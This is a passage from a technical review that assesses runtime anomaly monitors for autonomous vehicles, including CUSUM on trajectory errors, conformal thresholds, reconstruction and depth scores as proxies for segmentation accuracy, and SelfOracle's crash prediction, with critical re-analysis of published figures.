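*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies CUSUM to trajectory predictors, which forecast the paths of nearby road users. One of its error measures is the average distance in metres between a road user's forecast and actual positions. At each step, its version of CUSUM adds log(g(eₜ)/f(eₜ)), where f and g are the distributions of errors in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, this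 is the simple version multiplied by a constant, with the slack equal to half the change in the mean. The example's slack of 0.2 would suit a rise in mean error from 1.0 to 1.4.

CUSUM's main advantage over a per-frame threshold is that raising the alarm level b reduces false alarms much faster than it increases the detection delay. If the errors are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least e^b steps, while the delay grows only in proportion to b. Raising b from 7 to 12.8 increases that minimum more than 300 times, from about 1,100 steps to about 360,000, but slightly less than doubles the delay.

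In one demonstration, the researchers altered a vehicle's path from step 490, and the sum passed 7 at step 504. In a larger comparison on ApolloScape, a dataset of dense city traffic in Beijing, they set every method to the same average time between false alarms. CUSUM took 3 steps to detect the change when it was given both distributions, and 8 when it had only their means and variances. A method that compares each error with a moving average took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50.

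Engineers rarely know the distribution g in advance, so they may have to guess the size of the change. In one test, the errors rose by 2.5. A detector designed for a rise of 1 detected the change, but detectors designed for rises of 5 and 10 did not.

AUROC may not reflect a detection delay of several seconds. Doshi and Yilmaz (2021), in *A Modular and Unified Framework for Detecting and Localizing Video Anomalies*, note that a detector that flags only the later part of an event can have the same AUROC as one that flags the beginning. A driver has time to react only if the detector flags the beginning.

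Trajectory errors add a further delay, because the average distance between the predicted and actual paths over a three-second forecast can be computed only after the three seconds have passed. The published delays do not appear to include this wait, since they count steps in the error sequence. The "actual" paths also come from the car's own tracking, so undetected pedestrians produce no trajectory error either.

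### More than one normal level

Prediction errors have several typical levels, but the simple version assumes one normal mean. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) gives the example of a drive from a busy city centre to an airport. Errors are higher in the centre, where pedestrians, cyclists and stop-and-go traffic make paths hard to predict, than on the highway, where traffic flows steadily. A threshold suited to the highway would raise constant alarms in the city, but raising it to suit the city would slow detection on the highway.

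Two trajectory predictors were tested on ApolloScape, nuScenes and NGSIM, a set of vehicle paths from US highways. In each case, two overlapping bell curves described the errors well, one centered on low errors and one on high errors. The high-error curve accounted for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the predictor and dataset.

Their method, Mode-Aware CUSUM, keeps a separate sum and threshold for each level. At every step, it does the following:

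1. It calculates which level is more probable, given the latest error and how common each level is.
2. It adds the evidence from that error to the sum for that level and leaves the other sum unchanged.
3. It recalculates the threshold for that level from the spread of the last 50 errors there, and moves the old threshold a tenth of the way towards the new value.
4. It raises an alarm if the sum reaches the threshold.

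The table compares it with ordinary CUSUM on simulated error sequences. "Delay" is the worst-case average, in steps.

| How the level changes | Delay, ordinary | Delay, mode-aware | Steps between false alarms, ordinary | Steps between false alarms, mode-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the previous level | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| No fixed pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
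| At random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

Guo and Su consider the second and third rows closest to real driving. In those rows, the delay falls by 40% and 30%, and false alarms are slightly more than half as frequent. The gain is small when the level rarely changes, because a single threshold then works nearly as well. Even the improved false alarm rates are high for a car. At 10 steps a second, a false alarm every 2,200 steps means one in less than four minutes.

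The method infers the level from the error alone, because the number of road users, their speeds and the map did not reliably indicate a switch. As a result, it could miss some problems. Suppose errors average 1 m at the low level and 3 m at the high level. If the predictor starts failing on a quiet road, and errors suddenly rise to 3 m and stay there, the method will assign them to the high level, where 3 m is normal, and may attribute them to a difficult street.

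The unusual events in these tests are also artificial. The researchers shifted recorded paths slightly, starting at a known moment so that they could measure the delay exactly, and kept the motion physically plausible. A tracker that misplaces a car by half a metre might have a similar effect, so the tests are somewhat relevant to perception, but the researchers did not compare the alarms with real perception failures.

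A later method drops the assumption that each error is independent of the one before. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, found that the chance of the error switching levels at each step ranged from 15% for cars following one another on a highway to 91% in areas crowded with pedestrians. Their detector compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs seen in familiar driving. The sequences 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 contain the same errors but different pairs, so the detector can detect a change in order alone. It reduced detection delay by 15% to 35% compared with earlier sequential methods at a similar false alarm rate. Its mathematical limits on delay and false alarms hold only while errors in familiar driving follow the pattern learned in training.

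### When a threshold goes stale

A threshold reflects the conditions in which engineers collected the normal errors, so it can become outdated when those conditions change. When Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in simulation, adding rain, snow, fog or darkness raised the same autoencoder's false alarm rate from 4.6% to 11.9% at the 5% setting, and from 0.2% to 5.2% at the 1% setting. These rates are percentages of the windows that were not soon followed by a crash or departure from the road.

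A small change in the errors can have a large effect on the false alarm rate because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution. If a new camera raises every error in the gamma example by 20%, the share of normal frames above 0.065 rises from 1% to 6.6%, and the alarm flags about 2,400 of them an hour instead of 360.

If the camera instead lowers every error by 20%, only about 12 normal frames an hour exceed the threshold. An anomaly that would have scored 0.07 now scores 0.056 and goes unnoticed. Slight blur on a lens could lower the errors by removing fine texture that is hard to predict. The second case is more dangerous because fewer alarms look like an improvement.

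A new city can also shift the scores, as Jaiswal's comparison of training data suggests, and so can new software. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes how over-the-air updates change what is normal for a car's software services, so that fixed detectors get worse without warning. The system it proposes runs three statistical tests for changes in the incoming data and reports a change only when all three agree. This limits false reports but makes the system more likely to miss a gradual change. After a change is reported, a human operator can guide the retraining.

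Recalculating the threshold automatically from recent driving would avoid the need for an operator, but if a camera deteriorates slowly, the threshold could rise with its errors and the alarm may never sound. Engineers can reduce this risk by rerunning a fixed set of labelled clips after each software update, and by checking the camera against a known target.

### What statistical guarantees cover

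Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming a gamma curve or any other distribution. Suppose engineers record 99 ordinary drives, note the highest score in each and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these values. If the next ordinary drive is exchangeable with the others, meaning that it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Because each drive counts as one unit, the frames within it need not be independent.

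*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a version of this for robots, with a threshold that changes over the course of a task. The method limits the share of successful runs that raise any false alarm, if the calibration runs and the new runs are exchangeable. Drives in a new city or with a new camera break that condition. The guarantee is also an average over drives, so if 4% of drives are in snow and every one of them raises a false alarm, the overall rate can still be below 5%.

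A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed failures. To limit those, engineers have to calibrate the threshold on recorded failures, which normality models are meant to work without. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) used 50 unsafe runs for each calibration, and the share of failures missed in testing stayed below the chosen limit. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) found that a less accurate score didn't break the limit on missed failures but caused more false alarms. With a random score, for instance, an alarm that misses only 5% of failures would also flag about 95% of harmless moments.

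*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a conformal threshold that guarantees recall and another threshold that maximizes the F1 score, which balances recall and precision. The first better suits cases where a missed event is worse than a false alarm, but both need labels for every time step. For a perception monitor, someone would have to label the moments when perception failed.

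The basic conformal guarantee covers a single test, but a car checks its score many times a second. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adapts the method to repeated checks by calibrating on whole trajectories with known correct outputs. Those trajectories must come from the same distribution as the later drives. Responding to the alarm can break this condition, since a car that slows down at every alarm may produce different scores from those in the calibration drives. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not automatically carry over when the control policy changes.

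## Testing the score against perception errors

To test whether a score raises alarms when perception is failing, researchers need to measure both the score and the perception error on the same images. The alarm threshold only determines how often the score raises an alarm. The best-measured evidence of this kind is for reconstruction error, not forecast error.

Studies that test forecast errors against perception mistakes are hard to find. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys systems that compare predicted with observed outcomes while a machine is running, but its examples are robot tasks such as surgery, two-armed manipulation and industrial inspection. The inspection study comes closest to such a test.

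Several of the reconstruction studies come from the Technical University of Braunschweig, as does the 2019 corner-case score. They monitor semantic segmentation. A car can't compute its mIoU while driving because the images it records have no labels, so the studies try to estimate mIoU from something the car can compute.

### Five sets of images

In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder and a segmentation network on the same images and ran them side by side. They tested whether the autoencoder's average PSNR fell on the same datasets where the segmentation network's mIoU fell, using human labels for every pixel as the ground truth.

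They used five sets of images: the training and validation parts of Cityscapes (German cities), the same two parts of Berkeley DeepDrive (the United States), and 200 images from KITTI, recorded in and around one German city. They ran the experiment twice, once with models trained on Cityscapes and once with models trained on Berkeley DeepDrive.

| Images | PSNR, Cityscapes models | mIoU, Cityscapes models | PSNR, Berkeley models | mIoU, Berkeley models |
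|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 29.55 dB | 81.2% | 25.18 dB | 45.5% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 28.24 dB | 66.7% | 25.13 dB | 43.9% |
| Berkeley, training | 21.01 dB | 23.1% | 25.87 dB | 53.8% |
| Berkeley, validation | 21.26 dB | 26.7% | 25.37 dB | 49.0% |
| KITTI | 20.13 dB | 51.1% | 22.10 dB | 44.1% |

Kendall's rank correlation compares the two rankings by taking the share of dataset pairs that both put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. Five datasets make ten pairs. With the Cityscapes models, PSNR and mIoU put eight pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. With the Berkeley models, only one pair is in opposite orders, so the correlation is 0.8.

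Five datasets are too few to show much. They can be ranked in 120 ways, 14 of which would give a correlation of at least 0.6, so a random ranking would do as well about 12% of the time. Five of the 120 would give at least 0.8, or about 4%. The five sets are also not independent, since four of them come from splitting two datasets in half. Both models were trained on one of the five and, as expected, do best on it. Without that set, the correlations fall to 0.33 and 0.67.

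Both disagreements in the Cityscapes experiment involve KITTI. It has the lowest PSNR, but the segmentation network does about twice as well on it as on the Berkeley images. A monitor that relied on PSNR would rank KITTI as the worst of the three unfamiliar sets, although the network segments it best. Löhdefink and colleagues infer that a change of setting affects copying an image more than segmenting it. KITTI's German streets may look familiar enough to segment, while its different camera and image format make the pixels harder to copy.

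They also proposed a more elaborate measure, the earth mover's distance between the histogram of PSNR values for the training images and the histogram for new images. It is a form of the Wasserstein distance, which surprise potential also uses. If the PSNR drops by 2 dB for half of the images and stays the same for the rest, the distance is 1 dB. They expected this measure to be less sensitive to a few odd images than the average PSNR.

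In their results, however, the distance is almost exactly the difference between the averages. For the Cityscapes models and KITTI, the distance is 9.41 dB and the averages differ by 29.55 − 20.13 = 9.42 dB. The other values also match to within 0.01 dB, and the rank correlations are still 0.6 and 0.8. In one dimension, the distance always equals the difference between the averages when the whole histogram shifts in the same direction.

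The suggested alarm threshold is twice the distance measured on validation images from the model's own dataset. For the Berkeley models this is 1.02 dB, so KITTI (3.77 dB) raises an alarm and the Cityscapes validation images (0.74 dB) do not. Yet the segmentation network is about equally accurate on both sets, at 44.1% and 43.9%. The method also scores images in batches, so it can't identify the frame in which segmentation went wrong.

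### An estimate for every image

Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder*, wanted an accuracy estimate for each image. Instead of a separate autoencoder, they reused part of the network they were monitoring:

1. Train a segmentation network on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, then freeze it. Its encoder turns an image into features, and its decoder turns the features into labels.
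2. Attach another decoder to the same encoder, and train only this decoder to rebuild the image from the features.
3. Compute the PSNR between the rebuilt image and the camera image.
4. On labelled images, fit a curve that converts PSNR into an estimate of accuracy: estimated mIoU = θ₀ + θ₁ × PSNR + θ₂ × PSNR².
5. On the road, apply the curve to each new image.

Freezing the network keeps its segmentation accuracy unchanged. The hope is that when the encoder handles an image badly, both decoders do worse, and the car can measure one decoder's error without labels.

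To cover a wide range of accuracy, the researchers distorted the images in four ways. Two were random: Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel slightly, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels to extreme values. The other two, FGSM and PGD, are adversarial attacks, which calculate small pixel changes to increase the segmentation error as much as possible. The researchers applied each distortion at 12 strengths, from 0.25 to 32 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Including the clean original, this gives 49 versions of each image.

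The table gives the Pearson correlation between PSNR and mIoU for the chosen decoder design. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Condition | Cityscapes, 59 images | KITTI, 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| FGSM attack | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| PGD attack | 0.85 | 0.77 |
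| All data together | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Clean images only | −0.01 | −0.42 |

On clean Cityscapes images, PSNR had no measurable correlation with how well the network segmented the image. A weak correlation is still possible, because with only 59 images the true value could plausibly be between about −0.27 and 0.25, and some other decoder designs reached 0.19 to 0.24.

The KITTI figure is harder to attribute to chance, because the correlation was negative for every decoder design tested. The network tended to do worse at segmenting images that the decoder copied well. Bär and colleagues don't explain why, but one possibility is that an image with large plain surfaces is easy to copy, while the few small objects in it are still hard to label.

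### How pooling creates a correlation

The same images can give correlations of both 0.85 and −0.01 because the 0.85 pools all the distortion strengths. Suppose three images, A, B and C, each have a clean version and two noisy ones. The network always segments B worst, perhaps because it shows a street with unusual vehicles.

| Version | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29 dB, 60% | 30 dB, 45% | 31 dB, 60% |
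| Medium noise | 24 dB, 40% | 25 dB, 25% | 26 dB, 40% |
| Strong noise | 19 dB, 20% | 20 dB, 5% | 21 dB, 20% |

Within each row, the correlation between PSNR and mIoU is exactly 0. Image B has the middle PSNR in every row, so the score does not show that it is the difficult image. Across all nine points, however, the correlation is 0.90, because noise lowers both PSNR and mIoU from one row to the next. A straight line fitted to these points predicts an mIoU of 54% for the clean version of image B, which is 9 percentage points too high.

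Bär and colleagues checked their own data for this effect. The correlation was rather low at single strengths of the FGSM attack, and similarly low for the other distortions. They concluded that the overall correlation is high only because stronger distortion lowers both PSNR and mIoU.

Part of the fall in PSNR may not depend on the encoder. The car has no clean image, so it compares the rebuilt image with the noisy one. If the noise has a typical size of 32 brightness levels, even a decoder that recovered the clean scene perfectly would have an MSE of (32/255)² = 0.0157, which is a PSNR of 18 dB. On clean Cityscapes validation images, a decoder of this type averaged about 30 dB, so much of the drop could come from the noise itself. This fits the paper's observation that PSNR depended almost entirely on the strength of a distortion, whereas mIoU also depended on its type. A random disturbance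 and an attack of the same strength can therefore give similar PSNR but very different mIoU.

The researchers do not regard the missing correlation on clean images as a practical problem. They argue that a high PSNR means accuracy is high on average, so the car could ignore the estimate above some PSNR threshold. This is reasonable for detecting a noisy camera, but the method would miss any failure in an image above the threshold. Their own plots also show that the estimates were least accurate where segmentation worked best.

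Pooling can mislead in the same way when the groups are driving situations instead of noise levels. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*) trained classifiers to predict when a planning network's intended heading would differ by more than 10 degrees from the human driver's. One classifier reached an AUROC of 91%, but this mainly reflected the difference between turning and driving straight. Large heading differences are rare on straight roads and common in turns, and a classifier that received only the driving command (such as "turn left") reached 79.5%. Among strongly curved paths, where most of the failures occurred, every classifier performed close to chance.

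### Errors of ten points

Bär and colleagues fitted their curve on the 59 Cityscapes validation images and tested it on 441 others, again in clean and distorted versions. Its estimates were wrong by 10.1 mIoU points on average. If the curve gives an mIoU of 60%, the true value could easily be 50% or 70%.

That margin is large compared with the effect of a single serious mistake. Cityscapes has 19 classes, and each counts equally towards the mIoU of an image. Suppose a network that normally has an IoU of 80% for "person" completely misses the only pedestrian in view. The IoU for that class falls to 0, which lowers the mIoU by 80/19, or about 4 points. The typical error of the estimate is more than twice as large, so the missed pedestrian would be hard to detect even if the curve worked equally well on clean images.

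The main alternative uses depth. In *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), Klingner, Bär and colleagues added a decoder that uses the camera image to estimate the distance at each pixel. The car's LiDAR measures the same distances, and the score is the share of measured pixels where the two distances differ by a factor of less than 1.25. A quadratic curve again converts the score into an estimated mIoU. Because the reference distances come from LiDAR, camera noise does not affect them.

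Both groups tested on the same 150 KITTI images with the same four types of distortion.

| Score | Correlation with mIoU | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, curve fitted on Cityscapes | 0.73 | 11.6 points |
| Reconstruction, curve fitted on KITTI | 0.73 | 8.0 points |
| Depth, separate networks | 0.67 | 7.6 points |
| Depth, shared encoder | 0.84 | 5.3 points |
| Depth, shared encoder and four decoder layers | 0.88 | 4.1 points |

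Depth does better here, but the comparison is uneven. The depth decoder trained on almost 29,000 KITTI frames, while the reconstruction decoder had seen only Cityscapes, and the two groups monitored different segmentation networks. Reconstruction does better on Cityscapes, where an earlier depth method was off by 12.2 points, though on a slightly different version of the test set. Sharing four decoder layers improves the accuracy estimate but lowers the segmentation mIoU from 39.4% to 33.9%.

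The depth score has the same weakness on clean images. Klingner and colleagues plotted 20 images without added distortion and were surprised to find little relationship between depth accuracy and segmentation accuracy. They concluded that their method relies on both outputs getting worse together.

Averaging over time reduces the error but makes the estimate less useful for detecting a mistake in a single frame. With 11 frames taken 10 seconds apart, the error of the shared-encoder version fell from 5.3 to 3.0 points. The estimate then arrives 50 seconds late and describes the average accuracy over all 11 frames, so a 22-point drop in one frame lowers that average by only 2 points. Klingner and colleagues recommend averaging for slow changes, such as nightfall, and single-image estimates for faster ones.

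Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt (2023), in *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, returned to reconstruction and changed the new decoder's initialization, parameter sharing and connections to the segmentation decoder. In the results published with their code, the best version had an average error of 6.9 points on the 59 Cityscapes validation images and 6.3 points on KITTI's 50. These figures are not directly comparable with the 10.1 points on the larger test set.

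The 2023 results also show that a higher correlation does not guarantee a better estimate. On KITTI, one version had a correlation of 0.78 and an error of 7.1 points, while another had a correlation of 0.75 and an error of 6.3 points. The correlation depends partly on how much accuracy varies in the test, and this variation differs between segmentation networks.

More accurate segmentation did not improve the estimates either. Among networks with the same type of decoder, the one with the most accurate encoder had an mIoU of 74.8% on clean images, and its accuracy estimates were off by 12.6 points. The network with the best estimates had an mIoU of only 65.2%. The more accurate network may resist noise better, so its accuracy would stay high while the PSNR falls. Upgrading the segmentation network could therefore make the monitor worse.

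### Two models that disagree

Comparing the outputs of two models can reveal failures in ordinary, undistorted scenes. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* describes a system that uses two methods to classify each LiDAR point as moving or stationary.

The supervised stream is trained on human labels and combines a network that classifies objects by type with one that recognizes movement. The self-supervised stream uses no motion labels. It estimates how far each point moves between consecutive scans, subtracts the car's own motion and groups neighbouring points into clusters. A cluster counts as moving if its points have similar speeds and it travels faster than 4 km/h. Points that the two streams classify differently indicate a possible failure in one of them.

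This signal differs from a prediction error because the system never compares a forecast with the next recording. But it uses motion over time to check a perception output, and the check does not depend on the scene looking unusual.

The researchers established ground truth by inspecting 20,350 frames from KITTI drives, with the LiDAR points overlaid on the camera images. They used the surrounding frames to judge whether an object had really moved. The streams agreed on about 95% of points. Among the disagreements, the researchers found cyclists and walking pedestrians that the supervised stream had labelled as still, and a parked car that it had labelled as moving. These are perception failures in everyday traffic and good visibility, which the image-quality scores above are poorly suited to detect.

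The researchers published examples instead of counts, so the recall and precision are unknown. Many of the disagreements came from mistakes in the self-supervised stream, which labelled too many objects as moving when the car turned or drove over a speed bump, and often labelled fast oncoming cars on highways as stationary. In one scene, both streams labelled two walking pedestrians as stationary, so the system found no disagreement. The researchers call such cases rare, but disagreements alone cannot reveal them. The system also compares only movement, so it would not detect the error if the supervised stream mistook a stationary pedestrian for a post.

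The older camera system in *Failing to Learn* (2017) has a similar limitation. It looks for inconsistencies between an object detector, a tracker and the depth measured by a stereo camera. It can flag a pedestrian whom the detector loses for a few frames, but not one whom the detector never finds.

The LiDAR researchers did publish numbers for a second test, on 1,412 frames with unusual objects, which they call LidarCODA. About 13% of the points the system flagged belonged to these objects, and it flagged about 26% of the objects' points. As in the LiDAR benchmarks described earlier, the ground truth labels mark anomalies, not failures. Most of the anomalies are traffic facilities. If such an object stands at the roadside and both streams correctly label it as still, it counts as a miss even though perception worked. The 26% is therefore not the share of failures the system detects.

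### A forecast tested on gauge readings

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* tests a real forecast error. Its robot points a camera at gauges in an office and an industrial site and has to read them. The researchers sorted short videos, about 10 seconds long on average, into three classes:

- success, where the robot has a centred view and reads the gauge accurately
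- known failure, where it produces a wrong reading, for example because something covers the needle or the viewing angle is too wide
- anomaly, where glare, shadow or blur prevents any reading

Each video's class served as the ground truth. This label applies to the whole video and mostly reflects how well the camera could see the gauge.

The researchers trained two next-frame models, one on 14 successful videos and one on 14 failures, although the paper refers to a single world model. Both use the same frozen network to compress images into features. For a new video, each model predicts the features of every next frame, and its largest error is its score for the video. The researchers set each model's threshold at the 90th percentile of its scores on separate calibration videos. A video counts as a success if it falls below only the success model's threshold, a known failure if it falls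 below only the failure model's, and an anomaly if it exceeds both.

| Score and threshold | Successes identified | Known failures identified | Anomalies identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error in features, 90th percentile | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Forecast error in features, 95th percentile | 76% | 89% | 77% |
| Reconstruction error, 90th percentile | 40% | 49% | 49% |

The success model alone is close to a normality model, and the results give a rough estimate of how well it would work as a simple alarm. The system identified 34 of the 37 known failures, and each of those had to exceed the success model's threshold. Fifty of the 53 anomalies also had to exceed it, while at least 41 of the 45 successes stayed below it. The alarm would therefore have detected at least 92% of the known failures, with false alarms on at most 9% of the successes.

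Reconstruction error did much worse. The researchers explain that the compression network had learned to copy images in general, so it also copied the failed views well. A forecast from a model trained only on successful views is less prone to this problem.

The result is encouraging for prediction errors, but the setting was much easier than a road. The researchers assumed that the robot stood still and only its camera moved, and every video focused on one gauge. A poor view changes most of the image, whereas a missed pedestrian may fill only 1% of it. The test set has only 135 videos, and the researchers picked the 90th percentile after comparing the results, so the 91% is probably somewhat optimistic. Accuracy drops quickly at the 95th percentile because more videos fall below both thresholds and belong to no class.

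The alarms usually came two to three and a half seconds before a human observer could tell how the video would turn out. In the live demonstration, however, a single classification took about three minutes, mostly because the robot had to send its images to another computer.

### Degraded images and clear ones

The score is linked to perception errors on degraded images, but only a narrow range of degradations has been tested. Bär et al. and Klingner et al. used only noise and attacks, which add fine detail that a decoder finds hard to reproduce. Blur removes such detail, so it could raise the PSNR while making segmentation worse. Raindrops and dirt on the lens might raise or lower the PSNR, depending on how much of the image they cover. Löhdefink et al. tested natural changes of setting, and their results on KITTI show that such a change can lower the PSNR far more than the accuracy.

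In clear images, a score based on features may do better than one based on pixels. Advani and colleagues also monitored a network that maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. They counted a frame as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the labelled ones. They added no distortion to the images and measured how unusual each frame's features were compared with the training data. This novelty score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 64% to 73%, depending on the features used. With the best features, an alarm based on the score flagged 16% of frames. The average lane error was 66 cm in those frames and 47 cm in the rest.

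This correlation is stronger than the near-zero one on clean Cityscapes images, although the score uses neither a forecast nor a reconstruction. Some of the correlation may again come from pooling frames from different conditions, for example if night frames are both more unusual and harder to map. The measure also covers only lanes that the network found, so a frame where it missed a lane can count as a success.

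A monitor trained on known failures performs even better. In the same test, a classifier that received only the predicted lanes reached an AUROC of 82.5%, and adding the network's internal features did not clearly improve the result. In *FSNet*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark the pixels that a segmentation model had labelled wrongly. The network outperformed earlier methods on three driving datasets. Both approaches need labelled images to show where perception went wrong, and they may work less well on objects missing from those images.

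Engineers would most want a normality model for rare objects in clear images, but none of these studies tests that case directly. The distorted images show ordinary streets, the mapping test does not single out rare objects, and LidarCODA has rare objects but no record of whether perception handled them correctly. To test it, researchers would have to collect rare scenes with similar image quality, run the perception system on them, and check whether the scenes it gets wrong score higher than those it gets right.

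## Testing the score against crashes and departures from the road

Several groups test whether a score rises before the car crashes or leaves the road, without checking the perception output. A simulator can record these events automatically, so nobody has to label images by hand. But the outcome does not show which part of the system failed. A car may leave the road because it misread the lane markings or because it steered badly. Like DoTA's accident labels, these records also leave out harmless perception failures.

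### Seventy-two simulated drives

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle, their monitor with the gamma-curve threshold, on three small driving networks: DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network learned from a human driver to turn camera images directly into a steering angle, so none has a separate perception module.

Public driving recordings contained no crashes, so the researchers used a simulator from the online school Udacity. The three networks learned to drive three tracks in sunshine at up to 30 mph, and could complete several laps without leaving the road. Each network then drove two laps of each track under each of eight conditions, for a total of 72 drives. The conditions were sunshine, rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and the day-night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. The weather and light changed gradually in 60-second cycles, and the simulator put the car back on the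 road after each failure.

To decide which alarms were correct, the researchers divided the recordings into windows, at 10 to 12 frames a second:

- The 50 frames before a failure (more than four seconds) are the reaction period. An alarm here comes too late to count.
- An alarm in the 30 frames before the reaction period (about three seconds) is correct.
- The 60 frames after a failure do not count, because the car is recovering.
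- Other stretches of 30 frames are normal windows, where any alarm is false.

If the car leaves the road at frame 1,000, for example, SelfOracle has to raise the alarm between frames 920 and 949.

### What the 77% includes

The paper reports that SelfOracle can anticipate 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead. This result is for a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its compressed images, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of normal frames.

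| Driving network | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 149 | 47 | 304 | 76% | 13.4% | 33% |
| Epoch | 158 | 51 | 331 | 76% | 14.5% | 32% |
| Chauffeur | 98 | 23 | 392 | 81% | 9.6% | 20% |
| All three | 405 | 121 | 1,027 | 77% | 11.9% | 28% |

The paper's introduction reports 77% recall with a 1% false alarm rate in sunshine, but the results show a false alarm rate of 4.6% at this setting. At the stricter 1% setting, recall fell to 56%.

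The false alarm rates in the table also understate how often the score was above the threshold. Repeated alarms in a run count as one, and the later windows are left out of the total. For DAVE-2, a monitor that never raised an alarm was scored on 4,282 normal windows, while the variational autoencoder was scored on 2,274. If all the missing windows were repeated alarms, the autoencoder flagged about 54% of normal windows in changing weather.

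### When failures are rare

SelfOracle had its highest recall and lowest false alarm rate on Chauffeur, but also its lowest precision. Failures followed only 3% of Chauffeur's windows, compared with 8% of DAVE-2's, so there were fewer correct alarms relative to false ones.

If b is the base rate, the share of windows that precede a failure, then:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false alarm rate × (1 − b))

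The next table keeps DAVE-2's recall of 0.76 and false alarm rate of 0.134 and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 8%, as in the test | 1 in 3 |
| 1% | 1 in 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 177 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,760 |

With three-second windows, a base rate of one in 10,000 means one failure every 8 hours and 20 minutes of driving, a failure rate that would still be very poor for a car on public roads. In that time the monitor would raise about 1,340 false alarms, or one every 22 seconds. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, it could raise only one false alarm about every 11 hours.

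The false alarm rate of 0.134 comes from drives with bad weather and changing light. With DAVE-2's rate in sunshine, 4.2%, about one alarm in 550 would be correct. At the 1% setting, where recall is 55% and the rate in sunshine is 0.3%, about one in 55 would be. Both estimates are generous because they combine the false alarm rate from sunny drives with the recall for failures in bad conditions, and those failures are probably easier to detect.

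### A forecast with too high a threshold

Only one version of SelfOracle, a sequence model, makes forecasts, and its score is a true prediction error. The researchers also tested DeepRoad, an older method that compares an image's features with those of the training images. The table gives results over all three driving networks at the 5% setting.

| Monitor | AP | AUROC | Recall | False alarm rate |
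|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 32.9% | 91.5% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 32.0% | 92.4% | 77.0% | 11.9% |
| Simple autoencoder | 31.2% | 90.7% | 72.4% | 10.6% |
| Deep autoencoder | 30.1% | 91.1% | 55.9% | 6.1% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 25.5% | 86.4% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| DeepRoad | 15.9% | 79.9% | 32.7% | 9.7% |

The sequence model has the highest AP but caught only 50 of 513 failures. It ranks windows about as well as the variational autoencoder does, so the problem is probably the threshold. In sunshine it raised almost no false alarms at a setting meant to allow 5%, which suggests that the fitted curve put the threshold too high. A lower threshold should catch many more failures, but it would also raise more false alarms.

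The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer forecasting to reconstruction. The sequence model scores 0.9 points higher in AP but 0.9 points lower in AUROC. An autoencoder with one hidden layer does nearly as well as either.

### Weather that changes gradually

SelfOracle's accuracy hardly fell when Stocco and colleagues required the alarm as much as 60 frames, or about six seconds, before the failure. This surprised them, since earlier warnings should be harder to give. They caution that it may result from the design of their experiment, in which the weather worsens smoothly.

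As rain gets heavier, the autoencoder reconstructs the image less accurately and the network steers less well. The score can therefore be high six seconds before a crash just because it is already raining hard. The segmentation tests had the same pooling problem, with noise instead of weather. A clearer test would hold the rain constant for many laps and check whether the score is higher before departures than at other times. A sudden hazard, such as a lorry shedding its load, would also lack this gradual build-up.

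### Attention maps and disagreeing networks

SelfOracle's score depends only on the camera image. A well-trained network and a faulty one get the same score for the same picture of a sunny bend, even if the faulty one is about to steer off the road. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *ThirdEye* and proposed a monitor that uses the driving network itself.

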